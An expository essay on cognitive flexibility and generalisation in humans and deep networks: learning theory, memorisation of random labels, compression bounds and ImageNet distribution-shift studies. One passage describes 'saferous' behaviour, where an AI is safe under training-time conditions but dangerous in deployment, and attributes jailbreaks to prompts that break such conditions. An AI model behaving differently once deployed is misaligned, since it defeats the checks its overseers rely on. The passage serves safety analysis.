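# Cognitive flexibility as generalisation, and how deep learning copes with novel situations

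## Why flexibility might be a matter of generalisation

Cognitive flexibility is the ability to adjust thought and behaviour when the task, the goal, the rules or the surroundings change. A chess player shows it when trying to lose to a child, as does a driver in a country where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. Generalisation means responding well to cases outside one's past experience or, for a computer program, outside the data it learned from. Psychologists study both. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) do too, because critics have long complained that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems, produces programs that do very well on the tasks they were trained on but poorly when those tasks change slightly.

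Lampinen (2020) argued in the Stanford psychology dissertation *A Computational Framework for Learning and Transforming Task Representations* that flexibility and generalisation are the same thing viewed in two ways. On this account, every form of flexibility is the use of past experience in a new situation. If so, the complaint that deep learning is rigid is a complaint about how it generalises, which researchers can measure. Whether to trust an AI system in an unfamiliar situation would likewise depend on how far it generalises.

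### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple further operation and passes the outcome to the next layer. Deep learning is the use of networks with many such layers. The last layer might produce two numbers, a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are meaningless.

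To train the network, engineers collect examples, each an input x with its right answer y, and choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the network's output f(x) strays from y. The average loss over n examples is

L(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where w stands for all the weights together. Calculus gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower L. The training program nudges every weight a little that way and repeats the step a great many times, a procedure called gradient descent. Games usually call for a variant, reinforcement learning, because nobody has a list of right moves: the network acts, collects a reward such as points, and training makes the actions that earned reward more probable.

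A low loss on the training examples is of little use by itself, because a network could achieve it by memorising them. Engineers want a low average loss over the training distribution, which is the whole range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the examples came. They cannot compute that average. Instead, as Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, engineers minimise the loss on the training examples, which systematically underestimates the average. They therefore hold back some examples as a test set and score the finished network on those. The test score is a fair estimate only for further cases from the same distribution. There is no general mathematical guarantee for out-of-distribution cases, which differ systematically from those in the training distribution.

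In an example from Thalmann and Schulz (2025), every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, so a network may learn to recognise cows by the green background. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in training but not in general, is a shortcut. The test set will not expose it if the test cows also stand on grass.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in existing text. Engineers can adapt a trained model by fine-tuning, which changes its weights through further training on new examples. Users can also adapt it without changing the weights, by including instructions or worked examples in the text it receives, which is called in-context learning. When a model performs a task without any examples of it, researchers call this zero-shot performance.

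### One ability or several?

Human flexibility seems to include several different abilities. People learn quickly. They can play a new video game decently within minutes, whereas a deep network of the 2010s could need 900 hours of play, according to earlier work cited in Lampinen's *Flexibility in Neural Network Models*. They can follow instructions for things they have never done, and change goals, even to the opposite of what they have practised. They can switch between rules, which psychologists class as an executive function, a mental process that controls other mental processes. They can also apply old knowledge to problems that seem unrelated. For example, students who have learned how a weight bounces on a spring can apply the same principle to controlling a city's population.

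Lampinen approaches the items on this list through transfer, rather than assuming that each needs its own mental machinery. Transfer is the way knowledge gained in one situation applies, or fails to apply, in another. The student with the spring is a clear example. Fast learning is transfer too, because a learner with three examples must use what it already knows to rule out the countless wrong ideas that fit all three. Following instructions also involves transfer. A player whom a friend asks to lose at chess faces a new task, but already knows how chess works and what trying to lose means, and together these determine what to do. Lampinen uses "flexibility" for the behaviour and "transfer" for the principles that produce it.

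We can picture a person's life as one continuous sequence of inputs, partly shaped by their own actions, with no markers between tasks. Each situation differs somewhat from all earlier ones, and acting well means recognising how it relates to them and using that relation. On this view, learning a game, obeying a request and switching a rule are all generalisation, and they differ only in how the new case relates to the old ones.

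Lampinen uses translation as an illustration. A language model trained only to predict words can be given several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence. The most likely continuation is the French version of that last sentence, so a good enough predictor will produce it, and by 2019 language models did. The task is new if we call it translation, but it is also an instance of continuing a text, the only task the model was trained to do.

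However, the "new" task in this example may fall within the training distribution, because any very large collection of text is likely to include sentences with their translations beside them. Whether a situation is novel depends on what the learner has met before, and outsiders seldom know this for large models. This doesn't undermine the reduction of flexibility to generalisation, but it means we can't judge a model's flexibility without asking what was in its training data.

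### Why fast learning needs prior knowledge

The claim about fast learning rests on a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose somebody has put each of four photographs into pile A or pile B, and a learner has been shown which pile three of them are in. Two complete sortings fit this information, one with the fourth photograph in A and one with it in B. If all sortings are equally likely, any guess is right half the time, whatever method the learner uses. The same is true with more photographs. Averaged over all possible sortings, every learner scores 50 per cent on the photographs it has not seen. Even a method that always picks the candidate solution that does worst on held-back data does no worse on this average than a sensible one.

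In the real world, things that look alike often belong together, and causes tend to keep working tomorrow as they did today. A learner beats chance if it favours the kind of answer that tends to be right in its environment. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data, and this bias matters more when there are fewer data. For example, twenty photographs can be sorted into two categories in about a million ways (2²⁰). Knowing the correct category for three of them still leaves 131,072 possible sortings (2¹⁷), so the learner has to rely on its bias to choose among them.

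Lampinen concludes that all rapid learning must rely on the transfer of prior knowledge. This goes a little further than the theorem, which requires a bias that fits the world but doesn't specify where the bias comes from. A brain at birth has such a bias, and so does a network's architecture, though neither has learned anything yet in the ordinary sense. Lampinen is mostly agnostic about where prior knowledge comes from and allows that evolution supplies some of it. But if inherited structure counts as past experience, then "past experience" includes the experience of a species, and the claim that flexibility is the use of past experience becomes easier to defend but less informative.

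### How new is new?

A photograph of an unfamiliar cat and a job in an unfamiliar profession are both new situations, so an account that covers both needs to distinguish them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) does this with a scale of generalisation. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by searching every possible position is at the bottom. It does not generalise, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution after plenty of examples, as when a network sorts unseen pictures of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of related tasks and environments, including situations that the system's developers could not foresee. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share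 only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example of it outside biology, and thought that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached the broad level.

Chollet uses "flexibility" only for the broad level of his scale, a narrower sense than in Lampinen's dissertation. He also makes a distinction that bears on the problem of inherited knowledge. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers. A position may be new to a chess program, but if the programmer foresaw it and wrote a rule for it, the insight was the programmer's. Chollet wants tests of AI to take such borrowed knowledge into account, and he formally defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

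Liao (2020), in *Flexible Intelligence*, a memo from a research centre at MIT, instead defines flexibility as out-of-distribution generalisation, so recognising one more ordinary cat would not qualify. Liao proposes achieving it by converting the novel distribution into a known one. For example, a reader who cannot make out mirror writing can hold the page up to a mirror and then read it with ordinary skill. Liao suggests that a system could accumulate such conversions, and that they may play the role of knowledge. This account is more specific than Lampinen's, and it runs into a difficulty sooner, because the system must already generalise to find the right conversion for a kind of novelty it has never met.

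The word "generalisation" causes confusion because psychologists and engineers use it for different measurements. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) defines it as applying previously acquired knowledge to new, unfamiliar situations. The best-known psychological finding about it is Roger Shepard's 1987 law. When a person has learned a response to one stimulus, the probability that they give the same response to another falls exponentially with the distance d between the two, roughly as e^(−kd). This distance is psychological, and Shepard worked it out from how often people confuse the stimuli. Two tones an octave apart are far apart in frequency but psychologically close. The law describes how far a response spreads, not whether it is correct, so a child who calls every four-legged animal a dog is still generalising.

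In machine learning, to generalise is to make accurate predictions on new data, which the classical theory assumes come from the training distribution. Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three senses of the word: the process of forming a general idea from examples, the product of that process (a category, a rule or a trained model), and the application of the product to new cases. Cognitive scientists mostly study the process, which they tend to call abstraction, while engineers measure how accurate the application is. So a psychologist who reports that people generalise broadly and an engineer who reports that a network generalises well are not measuring the same thing. The engineers' standard is the useful one for deciding whether to trust a system, provided that it extends to cases outside the training distribution.

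### People are often inflexible too

Critics of deep learning usually set it against a nimble human being. Experiments on transfer give a less flattering picture.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a medical puzzle. A doctor must use rays to destroy a patient's stomach tumour, but rays strong enough to do so also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weak rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read a story about a general whose army could not march on a fortress along one road because a large force would set off mines on the roads. The general split the army into small groups, which converged on the fortress along many roads at once. The two problems have the same structure but different subject matter.

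Pedone (2001) summarises the results of this line of work. About 10 per cent of participants found the converging solution with no story, and about 30 per cent found it after the story. Roughly another 50 per cent solved the problem when the experimenters hinted that the story might help. So about half the participants had the knowledge they needed in memory and could apply it, but did not think of using it without the hint. Gick and Holyoak found that fewer people solved the problem without a hint even when they had read only the military story.

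In 1993, the psychologist Douglas Detterman concluded from such findings that experimenters need manipulations "with the subtlety of a baseball bat" to get transfer in the laboratory, and that transfer probably explains very little of what people do. Lampinen finds this tendentious but concedes that people are far from universally flexible.

An even starker case comes from geometry, where the old and new problems are nearly identical. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated slave some fifty questions, leading him to discover that the diagonal of a square is the side of a square with twice the area. (A square with side s has a diagonal of s√2, and a square on that diagonal has area 2s².) In *From ancient Greece to modern education*, Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011) put the same questions to present-day adults and adolescents, who mostly made the same mistakes as the slave and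 reached the same answer. When the researchers then asked them to double a square of a different size, almost half failed.

A follow-up suggests that the group average obscures a split between pupils. In *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman turned the dialogue into a 40-minute lesson at a science camp for teenagers. Afterwards, 57 per cent of those who had followed the lesson could double a new square, compared with none of a control group that had spent the time on a quiet activity. The successful pupils had learned a general idea, since they could also use the diagonal in other problems about area. The rest had memorised an answer and seemed to have learned nothing from the lesson that they could use.

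Old knowledge can also hurt performance on new problems, which psychologists call negative transfer. In Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiments, people practised a roundabout method of measuring out water with jars, and many kept using it on problems that had a much shorter solution. Thalmann and Schulz describe a related problem with people's preference for simple rules. When a category depends on two features at once, people can learn to sort the training examples as well as rats do, but their accuracy drops substantially on new examples, while the rats' accuracy holds up.

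Lampinen's account can accommodate all this, because transfer by definition includes the ways knowledge fails to apply. A person may lack the relevant knowledge, or hold it in too poor a form to transfer, which would explain the pupils who could double one square but not the next. They may not notice that the knowledge is relevant, as with the fortress and the tumour. Or the knowledge may be wrong for the situation, as with the water jars. Human rigidity is therefore no argument against treating flexibility as generalisation. It does weaken any case against deep learning that rests on a few striking failures, because people also fail in striking ways.

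### Does the account explain anything?

If acting well in any new situation is generalisation by definition, and acting badly is a failure to generalise, then no observation could count against the claim that flexibility is generalisation. Saying that a person lost a chess game on purpose by generalising from past experience does not explain how they did it, or whether they could also lose at poker on purpose.

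The study of similarity went through the same crisis. Psychologists often explained generalisation by saying that people treat similar things alike. In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that similarity is too loose a notion to explain anything, because any two things are alike in endless ways. Wu and colleagues describe how later theories addressed this objection by specifying how people pick out the features that matter in a given context, which allows the theories to make predictions that can turn out false.

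The claim that flexibility is a matter of generalisation is more informative once we specify what the old and new situations must share for knowledge to carry over. Thalmann and Schulz suggest that transfer between tasks depends mainly on whether a person can use the same mental representations in both, and that using the same mental process is not enough. Someone who plays the flute has a head start at the piano because both use the same written notes. But exercises that train working memory, the capacity to hold a few items in mind, should help little with other tasks, even those that tax working memory just as heavily. Many training studies support this prediction, finding that people improve a great deal at the exercise itself but hardly at all at untrained tasks, including very similar ones.

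That result could have gone the other way, so the proposal is testable. Evidence of a general capacity for switching or adapting that improved with practice and then helped on every task, whatever its content, would count against the whole account. Some risk of circularity remains, because a researcher who finds transfer can always claim afterwards that the two tasks must have shared a representation. To avoid this, researchers have to name the shared element before the test. This is easier in one respect with neural networks, since an experimenter can control exactly what a small network is trained on and change one thing at a time.

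When Lampinen wrote, experts disagreed widely about how far deep networks would generalise. In interviews from 2019 and early 2020, 25 researchers together named 40 limitations of deep learning. Fifteen of them worked in machine learning or computer science, and most of the others in psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy. Generalisation was one of five questions on which optimists and pessimists interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways. The other four concerned abstraction, causal models of the world, planning, and whether a learner must act on its surroundings to understand them.

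The optimists were struck by how well trained networks did on test data, and expected more data and computing power to bring new skills, perhaps including reasoning and planning. The pessimists thought deep learning still lacked some skills, including generalisation. They thought it worked well for well-defined tasks with large amounts of labelled data, but that most tasks people care about are not like that. Some of the disagreement may have been about words, since the interviewees seemed to mean different things by "generalisation" and "abstraction". The interviewer had picked them for the variety of their views, so the sample doesn't show how common each view was. One proposal from the interviews was for the pessimists to name the tasks that would change their minds, and for the optimists to try to solve them with deep learning.

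## Recognising new photographs with ImageNet

A new photograph of a familiar kind of object is about the mildest novelty a network can face, and recognising it takes only local generalisation on Chollet's scale. But researchers disagreed for years about why deep networks can do this, and the standard explanation came into serious doubt in 2016. The mathematics that has since replaced it applies only to new photographs from the same source as the training images.

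Researchers usually study how well models recognise new photographs with ImageNet, a collection of images from the web, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "goldfish" or "throne". The standard version has 1,281,167 photographs for training and 50,000 more that they use for testing. Random guessing gives the right label 0.1 per cent of the time.

### The gap between training and test error

Training error is the share of the training photographs that a network labels wrongly, and test error is the share it labels wrongly among photographs it was not trained on. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Inception v3, an image network from the mid-2010s, had a training error of 7.8 per cent on ImageNet and a test error of 22.2 per cent, a gap of about 14 percentage points. A small gap does not by itself mean that a network recognises photographs well, since a program that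 labels every photograph "goldfish" has a gap of zero but is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time on both sets.

Classical learning theory explains a small gap between training error and true error by the limited number of functions the learner can choose from. Let H be the set of functions that training could produce, and |H| the number of them. Suppose first that we pick one function before looking at any data. Its training error is then an average over n randomly chosen photographs, like the result of an opinion poll. The probability that this average is lower than the true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

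Training does not work like that, because it picks the function after seeing the data and prefers one that does well on them. The winner may just have been lucky with the sample. To be safe, we need every function in H to have a training error close to its true error. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most |H| · e^(−2nε²). If we call this probability δ and solve for ε, we get a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

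gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With 1,000 possible functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points. This bound depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm, so it stays small even for a large H if there are enough examples.

Deep networks are too large for this bound to be useful. A network with 25 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 800 million bits, so H contains 2^800,000,000 networks and ln|H| is about 555 million. Dividing by 2n, which is about 2.56 million for ImageNet, gives 216, and the square root is about 14.7. Theorists call a bound this large vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound excludes nothing.

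Other classical measures capture how well the learner could fit arbitrary labels, rather than how many functions it can choose from. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, explains one of them, the VC dimension, with a spam filter. Fifty emails can be sorted into "spam" and "not spam" in about a quadrillion ways (2⁵⁰). A learner whose VC dimension is 50 can reproduce every possible sorting of some set of 50 emails, but there is no set of 51 for which it can do the same. A related measure, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of the best function in H at matching labels chosen by coin flips. Both measures lead to useful guarantees if networks turn out to be bad at fitting arbitrary labels.

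### Networks that memorise random labels

Deep networks are very good at memorising their training images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the training images with random ones and trained standard networks on them with the same settings they used for the true labels. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, a version of Inception reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.8 per cent on the test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly, but it scored between 86 and 89 per cent on the test images, depending on the training method.

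On ImageNet, Inception v3 learned 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 fitted random labels even when the researchers replaced the images with pure noise. When they randomised some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share of wrong ones, so the networks were learning the remaining pattern while memorising the wrong labels.

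Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples, each made up of d numbers. For the 50,000 cropped colour images in their CIFAR-10 experiments (28 × 28 pixels, three colours), this is 102,352 weights, and the networks they tested had more than a million.

This result undermined the classical explanation because a guarantee that depends only on H must hold for any labels. With random labels, Inception v3 had a gap of about 95 points. Any valid guarantee for its H must therefore allow a gap of about 95 points, so it can't explain why the gap is 14 points on real photographs. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both fail in this way. So does uniform stability, a measure of how much the trained network depends on any single example, because its definition doesn't depend on the labels.

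Engineers use regularisers, measures that discourage memorising, such as penalising large weights or adding cropped and recoloured copies of the training photographs. These help networks generalise, but they aren't the basic reason why networks do so. When Zhang and colleagues switched them all off, test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.8 to 59.8 per cent, which is still about 600 times better than guessing. Regularisers didn't prevent memorisation either. With a penalty on large weights and a second common regulariser in place, the network still learned 91 per cent of the random labels.

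### Counting bits after compression

One way to get a more useful bound is to compress the trained network. Engineers can often make a network much smaller with little loss of accuracy, for example by setting many of its weights to zero and storing the others less precisely. Suppose our network of 25 million weights shrinks to a file of 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. There are about 2^800,000 files of that size, so ln|H| falls to about 555,000, and the bound for ImageNet becomes √0.216, or about 0.47. If the compressed network has a training error of 30 per cent, then its true error is very probably no more than 77 per cent. This guarantee is weak, but random guessing would be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* to obtain the first informative guarantee for realistic ImageNet networks.

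The file format must be fixed before anyone looks at the data, because otherwise someone could invent a format that stores their favoured network in a single bit. The guarantee covers the compressed network, not the original.

Compression passes the test that the older measures failed. There are 1,000^n ways to label n photographs with 1,000 labels, so describing a network that reproduces a typical random labelling of ImageNet takes about 10 bits per photograph, or 1.6 megabytes in all. The formula then gives a bound of 1.86, which is vacuous, as it should be. Zhou and colleagues also found in experiments that the more a network overfitted, the more bits they needed to describe it.

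In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) uses a more general version of the bound to argue that generalisation never needed rethinking. Before seeing the data, we give every function h in H a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights give the earlier formula. If we instead give more weight to functions with short descriptions, we can keep every network in H, and the term for each network depends only on the length of its own compressed file.

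PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this approach to cover many networks with weights close to those of the trained one. If many neighbouring settings of the weights work equally well, the weights can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits. These bounds can be fairly tight. Wilson reports one that, with at least 95 per cent probability, limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6 per cent.

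Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which these enormous networks are simple. Compressed size is such a measure, and the ideas behind it are decades old, so Wilson has a good case on this point. However, measuring it requires training the network first and then compressing it. The bound also does not explain why training produces a compressible network when the same architecture allows an astronomical number of incompressible ones.

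### Why training ends at simple solutions

Wilson's answer is a soft inductive bias: the learner can represent almost anything but prefers simple solutions among those that fit. The idea is easiest to see in a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, with terms up to a very high power. Suppose we fit it to data by minimising

misfit + γ·w₁² + γ²·w₂² + γ³·w₃² + …

with γ greater than 1, so that higher powers cost more. If the points lie on a straight line, the cheapest solution is the line, although the polynomial could have wriggled through them in countless other ways. If the points are pure noise, it uses the expensive powers and fits them anyway. A polynomial of degree 150 therefore behaves much as Zhang's networks do, generalising on structured data and memorising random data.

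Nobody writes such a penalty into a neural network, so the preference must come from somewhere else. One proposal is that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise may take up far more volume, so a search is much more likely to land on one of them. Researchers have tested this without gradient descent, by drawing weights at random until they hit a network with low training loss. Wilson notes that networks found this way can generalise about as well as trained ones.

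Wilson also cites evidence that, after training, larger networks can be stored in less memory than smaller ones. It is an open question why size should strengthen the preference for simplicity.

The same preference helps to explain double descent, in which a model's test error falls, rises and then falls again as engineers add weights. Textbooks describe a U-shaped curve, with the error falling as the model captures more of the pattern and then rising as it starts to fit noise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the second fall, which may occur if engineers keep adding weights after the model fits the training set perfectly.

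A linear model with n data points and d adjustable weights shows how this can happen. When d is smaller than n, the model usually can't fit every point. When d equals n, exactly one setting of the weights fits every point, including the noise, and those weights are typically large and erratic. When d is larger than n, infinitely many settings fit. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and as d grows, that minimum is taken over more settings. The error therefore peaks where the model can only just fit the data. Wilson shows the same rise and fall in a linear model and in an 18-layer image network, and traces reports of double descent back to 1989.

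Small weights can't fully explain generalisation, though. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear-type model to images of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390. By that measure the better solution was less simple, so any theory of simplicity bias needs a definition of "simple".

### Simple in which language?

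*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this question with a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. We know that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess the rule f(x) = x and predict that it turns 0 into 0. But another rule, which takes the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19, fits the three observations just as well and turns 0 into 9.

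The classical advice is to choose from a small class of functions. There are 361 straight-line rules, but there are also 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the odd one. Because the two classes are the same size, they are equally safe against overfitting. Learning theory gives no reason to prefer the straight lines, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no such reason could work for all possible functions.

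The past success of simple rules doesn't by itself justify expecting them to work again. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to sequences of problems, because past problems are themselves data, and every possible next problem is consistent with them. The same is true of evolution. If the first organisms had been a uniform sample of all possible functions, the survivors of three days of selection would do no better than chance on the fourth. Learning from experience therefore requires some initial bias, which experience can then refine.

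Their own starting point is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method from the 1960s that uses every possible computer program as a predictor. It gives each k-bit program a weight of 2^(−k) and predicts with the weighted mixture. We can score a predictor by adding up log₂(1/p) over a sequence, where p is the probability it gave to what happened at each step. The mixture gives every sequence at least 2^(−k) times the probability that a k-bit program gives it, so its total score is at most k bits worse than that program's, however long the sequence.

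Program length depends on the programming language, however, so "short" needs a reference point. Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs consult all the information that the learner already has. For someone who has the play at hand, "Text of *Hamlet*" fully describes a very long text. They prove that, apart from a small constant, another method can outperform this one only to the extent that its own code contains extra information about the data. This shows that no method within the learner's reach would do much better, though it doesn't show that the world is simple.

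This account of real networks is still a hypothesis. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the evidence that trained networks roughly approximate it is preliminary. The theorem also applies only to predictions expressed as probabilities. ImageNet models are usually scored by the number of right answers, and by that measure the ideal method is wrong every time on some sequences, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.

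The work also applies an old puzzle to AI safety. Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who attacked the notion of similarity, invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every green emerald anyone has examined is also grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined later will be blue.

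Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" in the same way. Let E be any condition that holds throughout an AI system's training but not when people use it. A response is saferous if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Under E, safe responses are also saferous, so no amount of data collected under E can separate the two. They suggest that most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to do what its training should prevent, work by creating a situation where some such E doesn't hold.

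A bias towards simplicity favours "safe" over "saferous" if E takes many bits to describe. It helps less if E is simple to describe, such as the request being in ordinary English. Developers can rule out a particular E by training on cases where E is false, but only if they have thought of that E.

### When the photographs come from somewhere else

All the bounds so far assume that new photographs come from the training distribution. The best-known bound without this assumption is due to Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Call the training distribution S, for source, and the new one T, for target. For a classifier h that sorts things into two categories,

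error on T ≤ error on S + ½·d(S, T) + λ

An ordinary test set measures the error on S. The term ½·d(S, T) reflects how much the two distributions differ for this kind of learner. Any two functions in H disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T, and ½·d(S, T) is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of functions. The term λ is the lowest combined error on S and T that any single function in H can achieve.

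The earlier network learned to recognise cows from photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One function in H classifies by the animal's shape and another by the green background. They agree on all the training photographs but would disagree on every new one if the new photographs showed only cows on beaches and horses on grass. In that case ½·d(S, T) is 1 and the bound is vacuous, which is reasonable because the training data don't determine which of the two functions the network has learned.

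The λ term matters when the correct answers change. If "football" means one sport in the old labels and another in the new ones, no function does well on both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that making the two sets of data look more alike may then not help. Engineers can estimate d(S, T) from unlabelled photographs, but they need labels from the new source to estimate λ.

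The bound describes a worst case. To test how networks perform in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). They took photographs that users had uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in about the same years, and asked online workers the same kinds of questions about them. They kept 10,000 photographs, ten for each label, and ran networks from the previous decade on them.

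All the networks did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The network with the best score on the old test set fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, which had started the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. Researchers had tuned their networks against the old test set for years, but fitting its peculiarities does not seem to explain the drop. If it did, the latest networks, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. Across all the networks, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a network that scored one point higher on the old test tended to score slightly more than one point higher on the new one.

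The new photographs differed from the originals in a less visible way. ImageNet's makers kept a photograph only if most workers agreed that it showed the object on its label. Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who agree the "selection frequency", and they chose new photographs to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. Average accuracy on this matched set was 12 points lower than on the original test set. When they instead chose only photographs that nearly all the workers had accepted, it was 2 points higher. Both new sets came from the same pool, and all the labels were correct.

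Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had gone wrong. They compare the mistake to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, their records match those of the rigged coins, but they are still fair. Similarly, Flickr photographs that scored well with ten or so workers had often done so by chance, because the average photograph on Flickr is less clear than the average one in ImageNet.

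When the researchers asked 40 workers about each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85 per cent for the old set and 81 per cent for the new one. After correcting for this difference, they could not explain 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the original 11.7-point drop. Most of the drop therefore came from harder photographs, and only a small part might come from models failing on new photographs as clear as the old ones.

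### Backgrounds, angles and textures

ObjectNet, a test set by Andrei Barbu and colleagues, differs much more from ImageNet. Its 50,000 photographs of household objects vary far more in rotation, scale and contrast, and often include other objects, whereas ImageNet photographs often show a single object on its own. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories also occur in ImageNet, which allows a direct comparison. Leading networks of the time scored about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

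Part of this drop comes from how Barbu's team ran the test. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the use of whole cluttered scenes to test networks built to name one object. Cropping each photograph to the object in question raises the scores. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) predicts that a gap of at least 15 points would remain, even on a generous estimate of the improvement. Unusual angles and partly hidden objects are difficult even without the clutter.

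An experiment with altered pictures suggests that the networks had learned to use texture as a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) gave a cat in a photograph the skin of an elephant while keeping the cat's outline. People go by the shape in such pictures, but a standard network trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent, followed by "indri", a kind of lemur, and "black swan".

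They then trained a network of the same design on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so that texture no longer identified the object. This network learned to use shape, and was also more accurate and more robust. The preference for texture therefore came from combining that design with photographs in which texture was enough, rather than from the design alone.

Ebtekar and colleagues consider a network that tells water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. For mistakes like this, they propose asking whether an ideal learner with the same data and background knowledge would make them too. If it would, better algorithms won't help, and the engineers need to supply whatever information makes people expect otherwise. Nobody can run the ideal learner, so we can seldom answer the question exactly, but in the experiment with altered textures, changing the data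 was enough.

### Old and new accuracy usually rise together

The regular pattern in the ImageNet re-collection is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on changed data, such as satellite images from later years and photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. When plotted on a suitable scale, the results often lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models tested on both versions of ImageNet, accuracy on the original accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the new version.

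Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose every photograph has a difficulty t and every network a skill s, and the network labels the photograph correctly with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

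Applying the inverse of Φ to the scores on each test set gives a linear function of s, so the transformed scores on any two test sets lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. The model includes only one kind of skill. If the model were right, a changed test set would merely be harder, and the best network on the old photographs would also be the best on the new ones.

More training data from the same source, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. In some cases, such as the wildlife cameras, models first trained on other data followed a different line. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, departed much further from the usual line. In 2021 CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, although CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. On ObjectNet,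 CLIP scored 72.3 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 32.6.

Much of the trouble with ObjectNet therefore came from training on ImageNet alone, not from a general limit of deep networks. But a collection of web images that large contains many angles, backgrounds and styles that were new to ImageNet networks, so the same photograph may be out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet but ordinary for one trained on the larger collection.

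The line also fails in some cases where it would matter most. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of breast-cancer tissue, then tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data, which stained and imaged its tissue differently. Among models that were 95 per cent accurate on tissue from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent (no better than chance) to 95 per cent.

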